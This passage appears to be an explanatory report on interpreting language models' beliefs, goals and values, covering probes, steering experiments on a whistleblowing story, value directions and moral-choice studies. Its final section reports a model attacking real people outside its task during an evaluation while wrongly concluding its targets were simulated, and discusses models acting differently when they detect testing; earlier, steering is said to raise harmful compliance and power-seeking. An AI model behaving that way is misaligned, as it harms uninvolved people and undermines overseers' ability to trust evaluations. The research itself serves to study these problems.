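In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes this kind of difference in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief, desire and supposition toward a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Knowing which concepts are active in a model doesn't reveal its attitudes. The concepts of killing and of humans are active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model may represent that banks often deny loans to members of some group as a belief or as a goal.

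Chalmers applies a loose version of these terms to systems without minds. A thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. Both states are about temperature, but we can tell them apart by their effects. Raising the reading tends to turn the heating off, while raising the target tends to turn it on. Researchers could look for the same contrast in a language model that handles complaints. Strengthening a belief that a customer has received her refund should make the model stop arranging one, whereas strengthening a goal with the same content should make it start.

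In practice the two are hard to separate, because actions depend on both. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a pair of definitions from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone who desires a thing tends to do whatever would achieve it, provided their beliefs are correct. Someone who believes a thing tends to do whatever would get them what they want, provided that belief and their others are correct. Each definition relies on the other. Decision theory makes the same point with numbers, by scoring each action $a$ as

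$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is how likely the system takes situation $s$ to be, and $U(a,s)$ is how much it wants the result of doing $a$ in that situation. Suppose a model is selling a used car with a hidden fault. Disclosing the fault scores 0. Hiding it scores 10 if the buyer never finds out and −40 if the buyer does. If the model gives discovery a probability of 30%, hiding the fault scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so it discloses. A model that also counts any deception as a loss of 15 discloses too. Only when the chance of discovery falls to 10% do they part: hiding now scores 5 for the first model and −10 for the second.

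To show that a model values honesty, a reading of its activations would have to predict honest conduct even when the model's beliefs about the consequences change. Most animals are easier to interpret. People know that dogs want food, so they can predict what a dog will do from its beliefs about unattended food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals. A model's statements are also actions, so when two of them contradict each other, it isn't obvious which should count as its belief.

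Chalmers notes that probes apply to belief-like states but don't obviously extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A researcher can label whether a text describes someone receiving care, but has no labelled cases in which a model is known to have wanted that. Sparse autoencoder features might come closer to identifying goals in some cases. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people, and Chalmers suggests that it may correspond to a trait of the model rather than to the concept of flattery. Another difficulty is that activations contain only currently active attitudes, while standing attitudes are in the weights. For example, an honest model may have no active state about honesty while it converts miles to kilometres.

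### Motives in a whistleblowing case

It is easier to test whether a model's words match what it represents. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) measured both at the same moment. They studied the motives a model attributes to someone else, so their results don't concern the model's own values.

In their story, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or tells the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model answered as 200 simulated members of the public for each version. It rated 12 statements about Dr Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, three each for duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm. Wu and Shi compared the ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies.

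When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about a point higher than people did and his self-interest about a point lower. It also rated his intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower across the four versions. When he went outside the clinic, it rated duty higher than people did. Four Claude models and five others showed broadly the same pattern.

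The model might represent little malice in Dr Bauer, or it might represent the malice but understate it in its answers. Its high ratings for virtue might likewise reflect what it represents, or they might include something added only in the answer. The ratings would look the same either way, which is the facsimile problem again.

Wu and Shi therefore took two readings at the position where the model was about to produce the digit. The first was the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the model's probability for each. The second was the score from a logistic probe for the motive in question. They had trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They then put both readings on one scale:

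$$I_{\text{int}}=\frac{s-\mu_0}{\mu_1-\mu_0},\qquad I_{\text{exp}}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_1-R_0}$$

Here $s$ is the probe's score and $R$ is the rating. The averages $\mu_1$ and $R_1$ come from training texts that state the motive, and $\mu_0$ and $R_0$ come from texts that state its opposite. Wu and Shi used intent to harm as the opposite of duty, and self-interest as the opposite of concern for others. If texts stating duty had an average duty rating of 5.5 and texts stating intent to harm had an average of 3, a rating of 5 would be rescaled to (5 − 3)/(5.5 − 3) = 0.8. A rescaled rating above the internal reading means that the model's rating indicates more of the motive than the probe detects.

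They registered their predictions in advance for two versions of the story:

| Motive | Dr Bauer tells | Internal reading | Rating | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | the clinic | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | the authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | the clinic | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | the authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |
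| Self-interest | the clinic | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Self-interest | the authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Intent to harm | the clinic | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Intent to harm | the authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |

The model's rating and the internal reading did not differ significantly for self-interest and intent to harm. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice and that its ratings reflect this. For duty and concern for others, the rating exceeded the internal reading by about 0.5 to 0.7 of the scale, so they conclude that the model's answers express more virtue than it represents.

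The result for intent to harm is less secure than the result for self-interest. Its estimated difference lies at the very edge of its interval, which suggests that the resampling used to compute the interval tends to shrink the gap. A standard correction, which reflects the interval around the estimate, gives roughly −0.30 to −0.12 for the clinic version, which would count as slight suppression.

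### Would the probes have found malice?

A low internal reading is weak evidence if the probe can't detect the motive in this story. Wu and Shi used only layers where the probe separated motives well on new events and where adding an irrelevant sentence saying that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon barely changed the reading. The probe for intent to harm also had to give a low reading when the story denied that motive. When the story said that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence saying only that he had a grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

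Free-response answers agreed with the ratings. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's explanations mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a grudge to the story, the share of Gemma's explanations that mentioned this motive rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence about moving an armchair, the share was 7% or less. The model can evidently attribute malice when the story includes a reason for it.

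The checks are less reassuring for the other motives. A sentence about a rivalry for promotion raised the rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the internal reading by only 0.03. The model's answer must have drawn on information that the probe missed, and the same could be true of its ratings for concern for others. Even when the story stated outright that Dr Bauer acted from duty, the rating (1.41 to 1.44) exceeded the internal reading (0.84 to 0.92) by about as much as in the original story. Part of the apparent excess may therefore come from how the two scales correspond.

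One piece of evidence for exaggerated duty doesn't depend on the probe. The model rated Dr Bauer's duty in the original story higher than it rated duty in the training texts that stated it explicitly. But reporting fraud may involve a stronger duty than telling a coach or a landlord something. The prompt also told the model to answer as a particular member of the public would, so its rating may partly be a prediction of that person's answer.

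### Steering the motives

Wu and Shi next tried to bring the model's ratings to the human level. They applied a push of size $\alpha$ at layer 33 by adding $\alpha$ times the difference between the average activations for texts stating a motive and for texts stating its opposite. Averaged over the four versions of the story, a push of 0.92 towards self-interest and one of 0.88 towards intent to harm raised those ratings smoothly to the human level. A push of 0.27 away from concern for others lowered that rating to the human level. The rating for duty hardly moved until the push reached 0.8, then fell steeply. It matched people's ratings at 0.90, but by then the rating for concern was 0.81 points below the human level.

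No single push reproduced the whole human profile, because each one also moved the other motives. Wu and Shi say the pushes act by valence, meaning that they affect good or bad motives as a group. But both pushes towards a bad motive also raised the rating for concern for others, and both pushes away from a good motive lowered all four ratings. Some of the effect may therefore be a general tendency to give higher or lower numbers. In an earlier experiment, a direction from concern for others to intent to harm was more selective. Random pushes of the same length could not serve as a control, because they left the model unable to answer with a digit.

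Steering along the probe's own direction did not work. A probe is trained to separate the texts as reliably as possible, and what separates them can be a tiny difference in numbers that otherwise hardly vary. At layer 30, the texts stating intent to harm and those stating concern for others were on average only 0.07 units apart along the probe's direction, compared with 20.6 units along the difference of means. Pushes of up to five times the 0.07-unit distance barely changed the rating, and some pushes of 10 to 20 times that distance left the model unable to answer. The successful steering used different directions from the probes', so it doesn't show that the model uses what the probes read.

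Wu and Shi state four limits. Their probes read only a linear direction learned from texts with stated motives, so a reading near zero doesn't rule out other information about the motive. The comparison depends on where the scale's zero is set, although the results for duty and concern were the same under three choices of zero. Wu and Shi wrote the training texts with help from language models, though three volunteers agreed with 98% of the labels. They could read the internal states of only one model, with 12 billion weights, so the Claude models' similar ratings might have a different cause.

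### Values by default and on request

A model may express a value only because someone asked it to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compared the values that models express when asked with those they express by default. The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. Models answered them first with no instruction about values, then with an instruction to prioritise one of the ten Schwartz values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. For each value, the researchers then took the difference in mean activations between the two groups, which gave an "intrinsic" direction from the uninstructed replies and a "prompted" direction from the instructed ones.

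The two directions overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering along the intrinsic direction raised scores on Schwartz's questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and steering along the prompted direction raised them by 2.21. The researchers then removed the part of each direction that lay along the other. The remainder of the prompted direction still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the remainder of the intrinsic direction raised them by only 0.47. In free-form answers, however, both remainders kept about half of their original effect, so the difference may depend on the questionnaire format.

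Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one gave similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Pushing models along this common direction made them follow instructions unrelated to values, such as which gender to use in a translation, and made them much more likely to comply with harmful requests. A model that has been told to value tradition may therefore talk about tradition partly because of a general readiness to follow instructions.

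Steering replies towards achievement along the intrinsic direction also often produced words like "work" and "project", while the prompted direction produced "achievement" and "goals". This suggests that the intrinsic direction depends less on the value's own vocabulary. But "intrinsic" doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds the value, because the direction may partly represent the topics that users raised. If a student asks how to revise for an exam, a good reply will mention effort and success whatever the model's own priorities.

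The researchers also tested the directions on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games. Steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. Choices in a game are closer to conduct than questionnaire answers are, but this test shows only how the model acts when steered.

### Choices after a good or bad deed

A model that valued honesty for its own sake should return money that isn't its own, regardless of what it had read about an unrelated deed from last week. La Cava and Tagarelli tested this before applying any steering. They had eight models play a character called Alex, whose history contained one good, neutral or bad act, and then make decisions like the one about the accidental credit.

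In five of the models, a good record made the moral choice significantly more likely than a bad one did. The largest difference was 15.4 percentage points, in Gemma 2 9B, and the smallest was 0.1, in OLMo 2 1B. These models mostly had Alex act consistently with the record, whereas people sometimes treat a good deed as a licence to be selfish afterwards. The models' choices seem to have depended partly on the kind of person they were playing.

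Alex's character doesn't fully explain the models' choices. When the record attributed the good deed to somebody else, the effect was significantly smaller in four models, but the deed still changed the choices of three. A good deed had a significantly larger effect than a pleasant event with no moral content in only two of the eight models.

OLMo 2 7B carried information about Alex's conduct but made little use of it. Its activations ranked a good record above the matching neutral one in 75% of cases, yet a good record raised the probability of the moral choice by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. In seven of the eight models, La Cava and Tagarelli selected a different layer for steering from the one where Alex's record was easiest to read. Steering could also change choices more than the record itself did, by up to 13.9 points more in Gemma 2 2B, so its effect overstates how much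 a representation of past conduct normally influences choices.

### Acting under test

In a more serious case, an agent with access to real systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. This happened during a security evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

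This looks like knowledge that fails to guide action, but the model's beliefs may also have differed between the two settings. While carrying out the task, it often concluded that its targets were simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. In expected-utility terms, the model may have given too little weight to harm, or too low a probability to the harm being real. The invalid arguments make the second explanation a poor excuse, because a model that cared about the harm should have checked more carefully whether the targets were real.

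If a model suspects it is being tested, it has reason to expect different consequences from its actions, which limits what any of these experiments can show about ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that a simulation has no consequences. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The effect may be small in some models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes an experiment in which Hua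 and colleagues trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.
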